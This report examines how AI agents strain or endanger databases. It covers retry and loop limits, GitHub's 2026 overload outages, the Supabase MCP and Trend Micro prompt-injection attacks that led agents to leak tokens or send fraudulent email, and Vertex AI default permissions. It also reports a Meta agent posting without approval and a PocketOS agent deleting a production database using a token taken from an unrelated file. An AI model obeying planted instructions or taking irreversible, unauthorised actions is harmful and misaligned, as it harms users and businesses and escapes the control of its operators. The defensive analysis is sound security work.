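The simplest limit in this case would have been to stop and ask a person. If the formatting tool had reported a permanent error, the agent could have set the record aside, moved on to the next one and left a list for an accountant. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that an agent that cannot finish explain what it completed, why it stopped and what would help, and save its state so that the task can resume. An agent working in a database should also close any open transaction before it sends that message, because a person might not read it for days.

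### Caps and legitimate long tasks

Caps on calls can also end long tasks that are going well. The loosest setting in *Persistent Billable State* allows 30 calls in total, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 30.3 tool calls per question in Berkeley-led tests in 2026. An agent that reconciles 10,000 ledger records may need at least 10,000 calls even if nothing goes wrong.

An agent that repeats itself can still succeed. About 40% of the looping runs that Chen and colleagues recorded ended in success, so a rule that ended every run at its first repeat would have stopped those runs before they succeeded. An agent may also have good reason to check several times whether a long job has finished. *TIDE* (2026) offers a finer test, which counts a return to an earlier state as a loop only if the agent then repeats the same route instead of trying a new one.

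Applying the limit to each piece of work removes much of the difficulty. With three attempts allowed per record, the agent could make up to 30,000 attempts on 10,000 records, but only three on the corrupted one, which would cost about $10. This approach suits ledgers better than open-ended research, which has no obvious unit to count.

A cap can also pause a task instead of ending it. If the agent has saved its state, a person can review its progress and allow another 50 steps. The task is delayed until someone does this, so a job that pauses at midnight may sit idle until morning.

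*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes a budget that refills over time. The design governs an agent's requests for extra permissions, but the same idea could govern paid calls. Each earlier request raises the cost of the next one, and the effect fades with age:

cost multiplier = 1 + λ × the sum of 2^(−age ÷ T) over earlier requests

Here λ sets how heavily repetition counts, and T is the time in which the effect of an earlier request halves. With λ = 1 and T = 10 minutes, a request that follows others made 10, 20 and 30 minutes earlier uses 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.875 times the base amount. If all three came in the last few seconds, it uses nearly four times the base amount. An agent that works steadily can therefore continue for a long time, while a burst of requests soon uses up the budget. If a permitted request would exceed the remaining budget, it goes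 to the owner for a decision. An agent shares its budget with any agents it starts, so it cannot get more by delegating.

For work that does not divide into units, a company can still set a cap well above its longest normal run. Such loops go so far beyond ordinary use that even a loose limit stops them early. A cap of 1,500 calls would have stopped the accounting agent after about six minutes and $5,000.

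## GitHub's overloaded databases in 2026

Even when each agent's calls are capped, the combined traffic of millions of users can overload a database. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned service where developers store code and work on it together, struggled with such traffic throughout 2026. Its databases record who may log in, which code changes are waiting for review and which automated jobs to run. AI agents do a growing share of the work on GitHub for developers, and several times during the year a GitHub database received more requests than it could finish.

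### Two apps and a cache

On February 9, the database cluster that handles logins and user accounts became overloaded, and services that depend on it failed too. In *Addressing GitHub's recent availability issues*, GitHub traces the overload to changes made over the previous days and weeks.

Early in February, new versions of two popular apps came out with unintended changes that raised their read traffic more than tenfold. The effect was gradual, because it depended on how many people had installed the update. If the two apps had previously accounted for 5% of all reads, a tenfold rise would have increased the total by 45%. (GitHub does not give their real share.)

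On Saturday, February 7, GitHub released a new AI model. To get it to customers quickly, GitHub shortened the refresh interval for a cache of user settings from 12 hours to 2. A cache keeps copies of data so that programs do not have to fetch or compute it each time. For 10 million users, the shorter interval would raise the rate from about 230 refreshes a second to about 1,390. The settings had also grown from a few bytes per user to kilobytes as GitHub added models and rules about who could use them, so each refresh involved more data.

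Weekend traffic was too light to reveal the problem. On Monday the weekly peak coincided with a wave of app updates and another model release, and the cluster could not handle the load. Engineers soon identified the cache change but took much longer to learn why reads kept rising. They also lacked switches precise enough to block only the excess traffic.

### How a database saturates

On August 26, a database behind GitHub Actions became saturated, meaning that it had no spare capacity and any extra work had to wait. Actions is the service that runs automated jobs such as testing new code. GitHub's availability report for August (2026) says that the company's shared infrastructure had not kept up with the growth of Actions. A burst of events arrived during the daily peak, query times climbed, and jobs failed to start or waited far longer than usual. The incident lasted 2 hours and 50 minutes.

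Queries slow down well before a database reaches its limit. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with one server and requests that arrive at random,

average time per query = time without waiting ÷ (1 − share of capacity in use)

If a database ran one query at a time, a query that takes 20 milliseconds when the database is idle would take 40 at 50% of capacity, 200 at 90% and 2,000 at 99%. Real databases run many queries at once, so delays usually begin later and then rise more steeply. In both cases, a small burst of queries adds far more delay at 95% of capacity than at 50%.

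Above 100% of capacity, the queue keeps growing until the load drops. Suppose a database can finish 10,000 queries a second and receives 10,500. After a minute, 30,000 queries are waiting, and a new one waits three seconds. If the programs sending them give up after three seconds and retry, the database receives the same queries twice and may still be working on the abandoned ones. Even if new queries then fell to 9,000 a second, one retry each would bring the total to 18,000, and the overload would continue.

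Replicas that fall behind can add to the load on a main database. Large services often send all changes to one database, the primary, and spread reads across its copies, or replicas. When a replica falls behind, a program that needs current data may read from the primary instead. For example, a primary that can handle 10,000 queries a second may already be handling 9,500. If a lagging replica normally serves 8,000 reads a second, moving a tenth of them to the primary would push it over its limit. After August 26, GitHub decided to restrict how often its software falls back to the primary, though it did not say how much such reads had contributed.

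GitHub's engineers first made a replica the new primary, which helped only partly. They then limited the flow of incoming events, but set the limit slightly too high. Suppose a service can process 10,000 events a second and has a backlog of 1.8 million. The backlog clears in 15 minutes if engineers admit 8,000 new events a second and in an hour if they admit 9,500, but it keeps growing if they admit 10,200. The engineers had to find a workable limit by hand, then raise it in small steps, checking the database each time.

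### How retries multiply

Retries can grow much faster than in that example when several programs stand between the user and the database. Suppose a code editor calls a gateway, the gateway calls a login service, and the login service queries a database. If the database is down and each of the three callers makes three attempts, the login service sends three queries for each call it receives, the gateway makes three calls for each of its own, and the editor starts the whole process three times. The database receives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 queries for one click. In general,

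maximum requests = kⁿ

where k is the number of attempts at each layer, including the original, and n is the number of layers. This growth is known as retry amplification.

The maximum applies only if every attempt fails. If one attempt in five fails at random, a single layer that allows three attempts sends an average of 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 = 1.24 requests. Retries therefore add little load when failures are rare and the most when a service is already down.

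On August 17, GitHub's load balancers, the machines that distribute incoming requests among servers, ran out of capacity in one data centre. About 20% of web and API requests failed at the peak. According to GitHub's account, reproduced in Pulsetic's *Incident with GitHub.com* (2026), slow replies then triggered a bug in VS Code, a widely used code editor, which began to repeat its requests for the tokens that give access to Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant. Traffic to the token service, normally 7,000 to 9,000 requests a second, rose to between 70,000 and 100,000.

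Two layers with three attempts each would produce a similar increase, since 3² = 9. But GitHub has not published the number of attempts, and it describes some failed requests as entering a retry loop, so k has no fixed value for them. The gateway was also retrying. Engineers reduced its retries, refused token requests at the load balancers and then let traffic back in gradually. Most of GitHub had recovered by 16:36 UTC, but the token service did not recover until 21:02, nearly four and a half hours later.

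A different retry problem had prolonged an outage on August 6. As Actions recovered from an overload, a bug sent some already revoked jobs to its runners, the machines that carry out jobs. Like the accounting agent with its null value, the runners kept retrying something that could never succeed. They did this instead of taking valid work, and the backlog grew.

GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* promises consistent retry limits, retry budgets and variable timeouts between the company's services. A retry budget limits retries to a share of ordinary traffic. With a budget of 10% at each of three layers, a complete failure would multiply the load by at most 1.1³, or about 1.33, instead of 27. Variable timeouts keep thousands of programs from giving up and retrying at the same moment.

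### How far agents are to blame

GitHub attributes its growth mainly to AI agents. In *An update on GitHub availability*, published in April, GitHub says that agentic development, in which agents write and submit code, accelerated sharply from the second half of December 2025. The company had begun a plan in October 2025 to increase its capacity tenfold, but by February it had concluded that it needed to design for 30 times its current scale. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), an annual review published in October, also links the year's record activity to developers building with agents.

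This claim is about where the growth comes from. GitHub does not say that agents stuck in loops caused its outages, and it reports other triggers for the main overloads up to August.

| Date | What became overloaded | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| February 9 | Databases for logins and user accounts | App updates, a shorter cache interval, a model release and the weekly peak |
| May 4 | Connections to a primary database | A change to the structure of a large table that was still running as traffic neared its weekly peak |
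| June 8 | Web servers for signed-out visitors | Abusive automated traffic |
| August 6 | A service that creates Actions jobs | A routine deployment that briefly reduced capacity |
| August 17 | Load balancers | A new traffic peak and a component that failed to scale |
| August 26 | The primary database behind Actions | A burst of events during the daily peak |

Agents may well have helped push these systems close to their limits, and the burst on August 26 may have included many events from agents. GitHub has not published what share of its traffic comes from agents, so outsiders cannot estimate how much agents contributed to any one outage.

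Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, argues that growth is a poor excuse. In *The Pulse*, he uses figures from GitHub to calculate that load rose about 3.5 times over two years, much of it in recent months. Other companies that serve developers, such as Vercel, Linear and Sentry, were also growing at record rates because of AI and kept up. Google engineers were preparing for ten times as much code months before GitHub began its own tenfold plan. Orosz also points to the technical compromises GitHub had accumulated over 18 years and the difficulty of moving to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, while traffic was rising.

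The figure of 3.5 measures past growth, while 30 is a target for future capacity. The comparison with other vendors is only suggestive, because Orosz presumes that GitHub's direct competitors, GitLab and Bitbucket, saw similar increases but gives no traffic figures for them. Orosz also concedes that GitHub is probably harder to scale than many services because it has to track so many code changes and running jobs.

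Growth continued after Orosz wrote. Between April and August, monthly commits (saved sets of code changes) rose from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion, a pace that would multiply them nearly ninefold in a year. Merged pull requests (proposed changes that a project has accepted) grew more slowly, from about 90 million a month to 130 million, as did new repositories, from 20 million to 24 million. The rise in commits would have been hard to absorb for a service planned around steady growth.

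Even so, Orosz seems right about the main point. The cache change, the retry bug and the missing circuit breaker were weaknesses in GitHub's systems or in software that used them, and would have been dangerous under heavy traffic from any source. GitHub accepts that growth "does not excuse these outages". Agents probably pushed GitHub's systems to their limits sooner than the company had planned for.

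### Shedding load and breaking the circuit

Load shedding means rejecting less important requests early when demand exceeds capacity, so that the others finish on time. If a database can serve 10,000 queries a second and receives 12,000, it can reject 2,000 background queries and serve the rest at normal speed. Without load shedding, all 12,000 slow down, and the database wastes time on answers that arrive after the user has given up.

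In June 2026, GitHub was testing this on 5% of its production database traffic, according to its availability report for that month. By August, overload protection for Git, the system that stores code and its history, had allowed GitHub to serve 6.4% more traffic. The time within which 95% of requests finished fell by 24%, and the longest delay by 78%. These results are encouraging, although GitHub does not describe how it made the comparison. A company that wants to shed agents' exploratory queries first would also need a way to recognise them, such as the briefs that Liu and colleagues propose.

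A circuit breaker automates the decision to reduce traffic. It normally lets every request through, but if errors or query times cross a threshold, it blocks or slows requests, waits, and then admits a few to check whether the service has recovered. GitHub had no circuit breaker for incoming Actions events on August 26, and has since said it will add one. A breaker would have acted at the first signs of strain, before engineers had diagnosed the problem. After the May 4 overload, GitHub had planned a similar switch to pause changes to large tables when a database runs short of connections.

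Agents' own tools can use circuit breakers too. On July 16, an average of 42% of requests to the web search tool in GitHub's MCP server failed because an outside search provider was having problems. In its July 2026 availability report, GitHub says it now limits the total time of each search and is building a breaker that will report search as unavailable after repeated failures.

On May 7, an automatic safeguard slowed writes to a group of GitHub's databases because several replicas had fallen behind. The lag was harmless because, according to GitHub's availability report for May (2026), those replicas were not serving users at the time. The slowdown delayed the internal events that start Copilot's agents, and automated code reviews fell to about half their usual number.

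### Limits for each client

A limit on each client keeps one program from using everyone's capacity, but its effect depends on what counts as a client. On February 9, a limit per user might have done little, because each person's app could have sent ten times its usual traffic and still looked harmless. A limit on each app's total traffic would have exposed the problem and given engineers specific apps to block. It would also have inconvenienced everyone who used those apps, but that is better than disrupting logins across GitHub.

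Checking requests against usage limits also takes computing power. By June, GitHub had moved about 97% of these checks for its API, the interface other programs use to access GitHub, to the gateway at the edge of its systems. Excess requests no longer compete with ordinary ones for the same servers while GitHub decides whether to refuse them.

Limits that are too broad or too low also cause failures. According to GitHub's *Some Copilot Cloud Agent jobs not starting* (2026), a protective limit on August 5 covered more traffic than intended and delayed every newly submitted cloud agent job for 52 minutes. On February 9, a surge of requests to Copilot's coding agent exceeded an internal limit, and 154,000 users saw errors, according to *Degraded performance for Copilot Coding Agent* (2026).

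The program making a request also has to recognize a refusal. On May 5, GitHub hit one of its own rate limits while starting new virtual machines for Actions. Its software was set to wait before retrying, but the limit returned a response code that did not trigger the wait. Vague error messages can mislead agents in the same way.

### Separating the critical databases

Almost every part of GitHub depends on logins, so the company has been moving login data off databases that serve other features. At peak, its new service for user data was taking about 500,000 queries a second off the primary database in June and more than a million by July. In August, GitHub moved 24 core authentication tables off its oldest shared database, which removed about a million queries a second from that database's replicas. GitHub does not say how much these figures overlap, so adding them could count the same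 queries twice.

GitHub also removed unnecessary queries. One set of changes eliminated 120,000 queries a second and about 59,000 seconds of wasted database work per hour. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so this work had kept the equivalent of about 16 connections constantly busy.

On June 8, abusive traffic overwhelmed the servers that handle signed-out visitors, and about 17% of those visitors' requests to the affected pages failed. Signed-in users were unaffected because a different group of servers handled their requests. A company could isolate its agents' traffic in the same way by giving them separate servers, provided that the two groups of servers do not depend on the same overloaded database.

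Separation takes time, and moving a live service is risky. GitHub paused the transfer of traffic to Azure for about a month after an incident on May 21 showed that the new environment was not ready. It relieved Actions more quickly by sending 33% of jobs from a crowded cluster to spare capacity. This cut the cache's peak processor use from 98% to 80%, which GitHub expected to leave room for about three more months of growth.

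### The record up to October

GitHub's monthly availability reports do not yet show steady improvement. They list ten incidents for April 2026, nine for May, six for June, eight for July and five for August. The latest report, Oleksy (2026), *GitHub availability report*, lists eight for October, up from two in Oleksy's September report. These counts are a rough guide because they include failures unrelated to load, such as expired certificates and outages at AI model providers. Incidents also vary in length, from 23 minutes to more than ten hours.

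One of the September incidents shows how a database can become overloaded without any rise in traffic. On September 23, planned maintenance on a primary failed and GitHub's software promoted a replacement, but several replicas could not resume copying from it. In *Quick thoughts on GitHub's Sept 23 incident*, Hochstein (2026) infers that the new primary was then overloaded by reads that the replicas would normally have served. The errors lasted about three hours, and the backlog took until the next morning to clear.

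On October 5, a partial network failure cut some of the connections between a GitHub data centre and the databases that its job-assignment service needs. Network Incidents' *GitHub outage, 5 Oct 2026, explained* (2026) describes how calls to those databases waited to time out instead of failing at once, and piled up until the service ran out of memory and restarted. Its jobs moved to a healthy region, which lacked the capacity for them and began to fail too. For about 90 minutes, most jobs on GitHub's own runners did not start within five minutes.

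A short timeout or a circuit breaker could have prevented the pile-up of calls, but the second region would still have needed enough spare capacity or a way to refuse some jobs. GitHub is now improving the job-assignment service to handle sudden increases better, and has extended a system that decides which customers' jobs get runners first when there are too few.

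## The Supabase demonstration: an agent that could read more than its user

GitHub's databases failed under millions of requests, but an agent can also do serious harm with a few quick queries if its account can read data that the person influencing it has no right to see. In 2025 General Analysis, a company that looks for security weaknesses in AI systems, demonstrated this on Supabase, a service that hosts PostgreSQL databases for app developers.

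*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) quotes the main steps of the demonstration. A developer uses Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, connected to a database through Supabase's MCP server. The database holds customers' support messages and a private table of tokens for other services. The developer asks the agent to list the latest tickets. One customer has hidden instructions to the agent in a ticket, an attack called prompt injection. The agent follows them, reads the private table and adds its contents to the ticket as a new message, where the customer can read them.

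Row-level security limited what the customer could see, but the agent connected as `service_role`, an account that bypasses those rules.

| Step | Who acts | Whose rights apply |
|---|---|---|
| Write the ticket | Customer | The customer's, under row-level security |
| Ask for the latest tickets | Developer | None yet, because the request goes to the agent |
| Read the tickets | Agent, for the developer | `service_role`, with no row-level security |
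| Read the private table | Agent, following the ticket | `service_role`, with no row-level security |
| Copy the tokens into the ticket | Agent, following the ticket | `service_role`, with no row-level security |
| Open the ticket | Customer | The customer's, under row-level security |

The customer only opened a ticket, which they were allowed to do, and never accessed the private table directly. Like Hardy's compiler, the agent used its own broad permissions to follow instructions from someone with far fewer. The stolen tokens could also have given the customer access to other services.

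This was a demonstration, and Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025) states that nobody had reported a customer losing data through MCP. It also rejects the claim that MCP bypasses row-level security, which it describes as "fully enforced". Row-level security did apply to the customer's account, but the same passage concedes that the MCP server may run with higher privileges. It did in this demonstration, so the rules did not restrict the agent.

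Willison calls the combination that makes such attacks possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker can write, and a way to send data out. Most attacks of this kind need several MCP servers to supply all three. Supabase's server supplied them alone, because the agent could read the tokens, read the ticket and write the reply through one connection.

### What Supabase changed

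Supabase first disputed the set-up, arguing that a careful company would not give an agent such broad access to live customer data. It then accepted that many of its users do this. They build apps alone with AI tools, have no security team and work directly on the database that serves their customers.

Its main advice is to keep agents away from production data and give them a development database or anonymised records instead, so that they have no tokens to leak. This works for a developer testing a new feature, but not for one who needs to read the latest customer complaints.

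In September 2025 Supabase did not yet run an MCP server for its users. It now does, but the two safeguards most relevant to the demonstration, read-only mode and restriction to one project, are still optional. According to Supabase's instructions, both are set in the web address that the agent connects to. Addresses copied from Supabase's dashboard include both settings. Using the bare address, as the sample configuration in the instructions does, gives the agent write access to every project in the organisation.

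In August 2026, Supabase also introduced a sign-in for companies that use Claude and the identity service Okta (Supabase, 2026). Each query now runs with the employee's existing role, and an employee who loses their Okta account also loses this access. Previously, only an organisation's owners could authorise the connection.

Supabase also began to offer access tokens limited to chosen resources and actions. Its older tokens allow everything the account can do, across every organisation and project. The new tokens went to a small group of users first and, at launch, did not yet work with the MCP server (Supabase, 2026), so anyone who needed a token for an agent still had to create one of the old kind.

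### Read-only access and its gaps

Read-only mode would have stopped the attack when the agent tried to copy the tokens into the ticket. In this mode, Supabase's server runs SQL as a PostgreSQL user without write permission. The server also disables other tools that make changes, such as those that create projects or deploy code.

The agent could still have read the tokens, which would then have entered the model's context and perhaps its answer to the developer. Supabase calls prompt injection the "number one concern" even in read-only mode.

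Whether the data gets any further depends on what else the agent can do. Willison describes an attack, found by the security company Noma, on Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building agents. The attacker submitted instructions through a web form for prospective customers. When an employee asked the agent about that entry, its answer included an image link containing other prospects' email addresses. A browser that loads such an image sends the whole link to whoever runs the image's site. The agent did not need to write to the database, so a read-only account would not have prevented the attack. An agent that can send email or post in a chat channel can also pass data on.

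A read-only restriction also works only if it is enforced. Datadog Security Labs found a flaw that let an agent run arbitrary SQL through a PostgreSQL MCP server that Anthropic had published as a read-only example. If the agent's database account has no write permission, the database itself blocks changes, whatever the server's code allows.

Some agents cannot be read-only. An agent that answers tickets needs permission to add messages to them, and the attack used that permission. For such an agent, the useful limit is on what it can read.

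### One project, a warning and a human check

Restricting the agent to one project would not have protected the tokens in the demonstration, because they were in the same database as the tickets. It does confine an attack to that project. If a company runs eight apps as separate projects, a malicious ticket in one app could not make the agent read data from the other seven.

Marking data as untrusted is a weaker defence. Supabase wrapped query results in a warning telling the model not to follow any commands they contained. It tested this on less capable models, which are easier to fool, and also tried using language models to detect dangerous text. It concluded that these measures lowered the risk but did not remove it.

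Even a small failure rate matters when an attacker can easily try again. If each malicious ticket had an independent 1% chance of getting past the warning, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeded would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Near copies of a failed ticket would probably fail too, but an attacker can learn from failures and change the wording.

Supabase suggests that companies that control the whole system use a more thorough separation, based on a design called CaMeL. One model sees the user's request and plans the actions. A second model, which cannot call tools, reads the untrusted text. In the demonstration, the first model would have planned to fetch and list the tickets, and the second would have read their text. A malicious ticket could have distorted the list, but it could not have added a query for the private table. The design works less well when the right action depends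 on the text, as when an agent must carry out whatever refund or address change a customer asks for.

Human approval could have stopped the attack before any private data reached the model. The developer had asked for tickets, so a request to read a table of tokens should have looked odd. Supabase recommends requiring approval for every tool call but expects people to tire of giving it. It also warns that part of a request may be off screen in the client.

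The number of requests makes that fatigue likely. Agents in the Berkeley-led tests averaged about ten database queries per question. At that rate, a developer who asks 20 questions a day would have to approve about 200 queries, and only two would have mattered in this attack. Asking for approval only before writes would reduce the interruptions, but the agent would already have read the tokens by then. It would be better to require approval for any query that touches a table the task doesn't usually use.

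### Access rules written in a prompt

Some builders give the agent a database account with broad access and rely on written instructions to keep it within the user's permissions. Park, of the security company Trend Micro, tested this arrangement in 2025 in *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*. Park built an agent called Pandora and connected it to Chinook, a sample database that contains customers' own records and restricted employee records. One prompt classified each question, a second turned it into SQL, and a third summarised the result. Only the prompts prohibited access to the restricted tables.

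A direct request for employee records failed. Park then supplied invented examples suggesting that the restricted tables belonged to the signed-in customer, and the agent returned the records. The database allowed the query because Pandora's account had permission to read those tables.

Park's second attack used text that a customer had stored, perhaps in a feedback field. When a service representative asked for that customer's purchase record, the text led the model to send colleagues a fraudulent email instead of summarising the record. A third attack targeted a store of earlier results that the agent searched by meaning. An attacker could add an entry titled like a common question, and users who later asked something similar would receive the attacker's text.

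Park ran these attacks on a purpose-built agent, so the results do not show how often the attacks would work on commercial products, but they do show which ones an account with narrower rights would stop. The invented examples would have failed if the account had not had permission to read employee records. The fraudulent email would still have gone out, because the representative was entitled to see the purchase record that contained the attacker's text.

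### Let the database check who is asking

A stronger design gives the agent only the rights of the person it serves and has the database enforce those limits. Ayende argues in *AI Agents Security* that a company should treat even an agent it built as an outsider with the same access as its user. A shop's agent could then read the current customer's invoices and the product catalogue. It could see whether an item is in stock, but not how many the shop has. It would make any changes through the shop's ordinary software, which applies the usual business rules.

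Suppose Ana is customer 7 and Ben is customer 8, and both have orders in the same table.

| Order | Customer | Item | Price |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| 101 | 7 | Kettle | $40 |
| 102 | 7 | Lamp | $25 |
| 103 | 8 | Desk | $180 |

Ana signs in to the shop's website and opens a chat with its agent. The shop's server checks her login and connects to the database as customer 7. A row-level security rule allows access to a row only if its customer number matches the one on the connection. If the agent queries all orders, it gets only Ana's, 101 and 102.

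Now suppose Ana persuades the agent to look up Ben's orders. The agent writes a query for customer 8, and the database adds its own condition to it. A row would have to satisfy

customer = 8 and customer = 7

No row can, so the result is empty. The model has been fooled completely, but Ana learns nothing about Ben.

The protection fails if the agent can choose which customer it acts for. A tool that takes a customer number is unsafe if the model fills in the number, because Ana can get it to enter 8. The server should insert the number from Ana's login.

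A less obvious mistake is to store the customer number in a database setting that the agent's SQL can change. The agent could then switch the setting to 8, and the rule would let it see order 103 with an ordinary query. A company can avoid this by giving each customer a separate database account, or by limiting the agent to structured requests that cannot alter the setting. Supabase offers an MCP server that takes the second approach for an app's own users. It goes through PostgREST, a program that turns web requests into database queries and applies the app's existing row-level security.

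Other companies now also connect agents to their customers' sign-in systems. Snowflake's *External OAuth and configurable scopes for MCP servers* (2026) describes a setting that makes its MCP servers accept tokens only from the sign-in service the customer has chosen. Administrators can also control which scopes the server lists for MCP clients to request.

### An administrator's agent has an administrator's reach

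Giving the agent only its user's rights would have protected Ben, but it might not have stopped the Supabase attack. The agent there worked for a developer, not the customer who wrote the ticket. If the developer's role can read the private table, an agent using that role can read the tokens too. Supabase's new company sign-in has the same limit. It stops a junior employee's agent from acting with the owner's rights, but the owner's agent still has them.

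The agent therefore needs a second restriction, based on the task:

agent's rights = rights of the person ∩ rights the task needs

The symbol ∩ means that the agent gets only the rights in both sets. Suppose a developer can read 60 tables, and listing support tickets requires two of them. An agent limited to those two could not have read the tokens, whatever instructions the ticket contained. But somebody has to define the task's rights in advance, which is easy for listing tickets and much harder for a developer's open-ended search for a bug.

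Agents that run without a signed-in person have no user whose rights they could take on. Cloudflare's *Service token support for MCP server portals* (2026) explains how to connect such agents through its gateway. Once the user sign-in requirement is turned off, the gateway uses an administrator's credential instead of a grant from each user. Unless that credential gives only narrow access, a nightly job may have more access than any employee's agent.

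Readers of Ayende's article also objected that an agent with only a customer's rights can still harm that customer. For example, it might read a product review with hidden instructions and buy gift cards for the review's author. Ayende replied that this endangers one user and not the whole system, and that the shop's software can check each purchase. This distinction holds for a shop, but it holds less well when the user is a bank employee or works in human resources, as one reader pointed out, because that user's own rights cover many other people's data.

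### Default permissions in Google's Vertex AI

Developers often accept the permissions that a platform assigns automatically. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Double Agents*, a test of such defaults on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running agents. The researchers built a malicious agent and deployed it in a controlled environment. One of its tools requested the credentials the agent was running under from an internal Google service and returned them.

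Those credentials belonged to a service account that Google creates and manages. By default, the account could list and read every file in the customer's Google Cloud project that was stored in Cloud Storage, Google's file storage service. So an agent built to summarise delivery reports could have exposed the company's contracts or database backups if they were stored in the same project. The credentials also let the researchers download restricted software images from Google's own repositories.

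Some restrictions still worked. The researchers found a reference to another restricted Google storage area but could not open that area. The agent's token had scopes broad enough for Gmail, Calendar and Drive, and customers could not narrow them. But access to those services also required a separate permission, which Google did not grant by default. Google confirmed that the account could not alter the software images used in production.

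The test began with a malicious agent already in place. A real attacker would need to persuade a company to deploy one, for example by sharing it as a ready-made tool, or take over an agent that could obtain its own credentials. Unit 42 did not report that anyone had done this. But the test showed how much a single compromised agent could expose when nobody had chosen its permissions.

Google revised its documentation after the disclosure and recommended that customers replace the default account with one of their own. If the delivery agent's account could read only the folder of delivery reports, stolen credentials would give an attacker access only to that folder. Google has also changed how developers deploy these agents, so the researchers' original code may no longer work.

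Google now also offers each agent its own identity. According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, this identity starts with access to the agent's own logs, sessions and memories, the models it uses and a few similar resources. According to Google Cloud's comparison with service accounts, programs do not share an agent identity by default, and developers cannot create long-lived keys for it. This is a much safer starting point than access to every file in a project.

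### An exposure at Meta without an attacker

Sensitive data can also become accessible when nobody is trying to steal it. In March 2026 The Information reported such an incident at Meta, citing internal messages and an incident report. An employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval.

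Another employee followed the advice. Unauthorised employees could then access systems holding sensitive company and user data for nearly two hours, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. Meta classified the incident as Sev 1, its second-highest level. The company confirmed the incident and said that no user data was mishandled. It had found no evidence that anyone exploited the access.

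The agent reportedly posted bad advice without permission, but a person took the step that led to the exposure. This is more ordinary than the rogue agent some headlines described. The post was labeled as AI-generated. Restricting the agent's access to the data would not have helped, since it could give harmful advice without reading any of it.

If the engineer had been required to approve the post, they might have spotted the mistake. A second check before any change that gives more people access to sensitive systems would have been more reliable, because it also guards against bad advice from a colleague.

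## PocketOS: a token for domain names that could delete production data

On Friday, April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. It took a single request to Railway, the cloud service that hosted the database. The agent sent the request itself, unlike in the Meta incident, where an employee carried out an agent's bad advice.

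PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane, 2026), before anyone had recovered the data. Railway answered a few days later with *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab, 2026). When Tom's Hardware published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), it had seen no statement from Cursor, which supplied the agent, or Anthropic, which supplied the model.

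### From Friday afternoon to Sunday

PocketOS was using Cursor's agent with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, a virtual disk that turned out to hold the production database. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to its task and used it to send Railway's API one command, `volumeDelete`, with the volume's ID. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds.

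Within ten minutes Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, who replied that this should not have been possible. The recent backups seemed to have been deleted with the volume, and the latest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental businesses had no record of the customers who arrived to collect their cars. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Businesses that had signed up in the previous three months were missing from the restored database, but the payment service Stripe was still charging them.

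Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Crane, however, wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data, but the rental businesses were already working again from the old copy. The data came back on Sunday. Crane and Cooper both said publicly that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in touch, according to Good Morning America (2026). If so, most of the two days passed before the recovery began.

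### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane calls this reply a confession. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to be wary of details that came from the chatbot.

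That caution is justified because a language model asked to explain an earlier action generates a likely explanation from the conversation so far. It has no record of the computation behind the action. If the user is upset, the model is also likely to apologize. The agent may well have assumed that the volume belonged to staging, but it could have produced the same text if something else had caused the deletion.

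Other evidence supports parts of the reply. Crane and Railway report the same command, and both say that nobody had asked for a deletion. Crane also found that the rules quoted in the reply matched Cursor's published instructions and PocketOS's own. But the quoted rule against destructive git commands doesn't literally cover deleting a Railway volume, though the deletion violated its spirit. Crane concludes that written instructions to a model are only advisory, and that the systems it connects to have to enforce the limits. The deletion supports that conclusion whatever the agent's reasons were.

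### Two accounts of the token

Crane and Railway agree on more than the tone of Crane's post suggests.

| | Crane, for PocketOS | Abdelwahab, for Railway |
|---|---|---|
| What the token was for | Adding and removing domain names | Not discussed |
| What it allowed | Everything, including deleting volumes | Everything in the account |
| Guidance when creating it | No warning that it could do more | The right choice was not obvious |
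| Narrower tokens | None existed | Three narrower kinds existed |
| Backups | Deleted with the volume | Looked unavailable, but Railway recovered the data |

The main dispute is about narrower tokens, and each side is partly right. Railway's *Public API* lists three kinds of token that customers can create in the dashboard. It also lists OAuth, which lets a user approve specific permissions for an outside program.

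| Token | Where it works | Could it have deleted the production volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Everything its owner can reach | Yes, and it did |
| Workspace | One workspace | Yes, if the database was in that workspace |
| Project, for production | The production environment | Probably |
| Project, for staging | The staging environment | No |
| OAuth | Whatever the user approved | Only with an administrator's permission |

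The three dashboard tokens differ in where they work, and Railway's documentation describes no way to restrict them to particular operations. If PocketOS had to change the domains of its live services, even the narrowest token would have covered production, where the database was. So Crane was wrong that Railway could not limit a token to one environment, but right that it offered no simple token for domains alone. OAuth does separate deletion from other actions. A Railway employee explained in a support thread started by brezzy1337 that OAuth tokens need an administrator's scope to delete things, while personal API tokens bypass that check.

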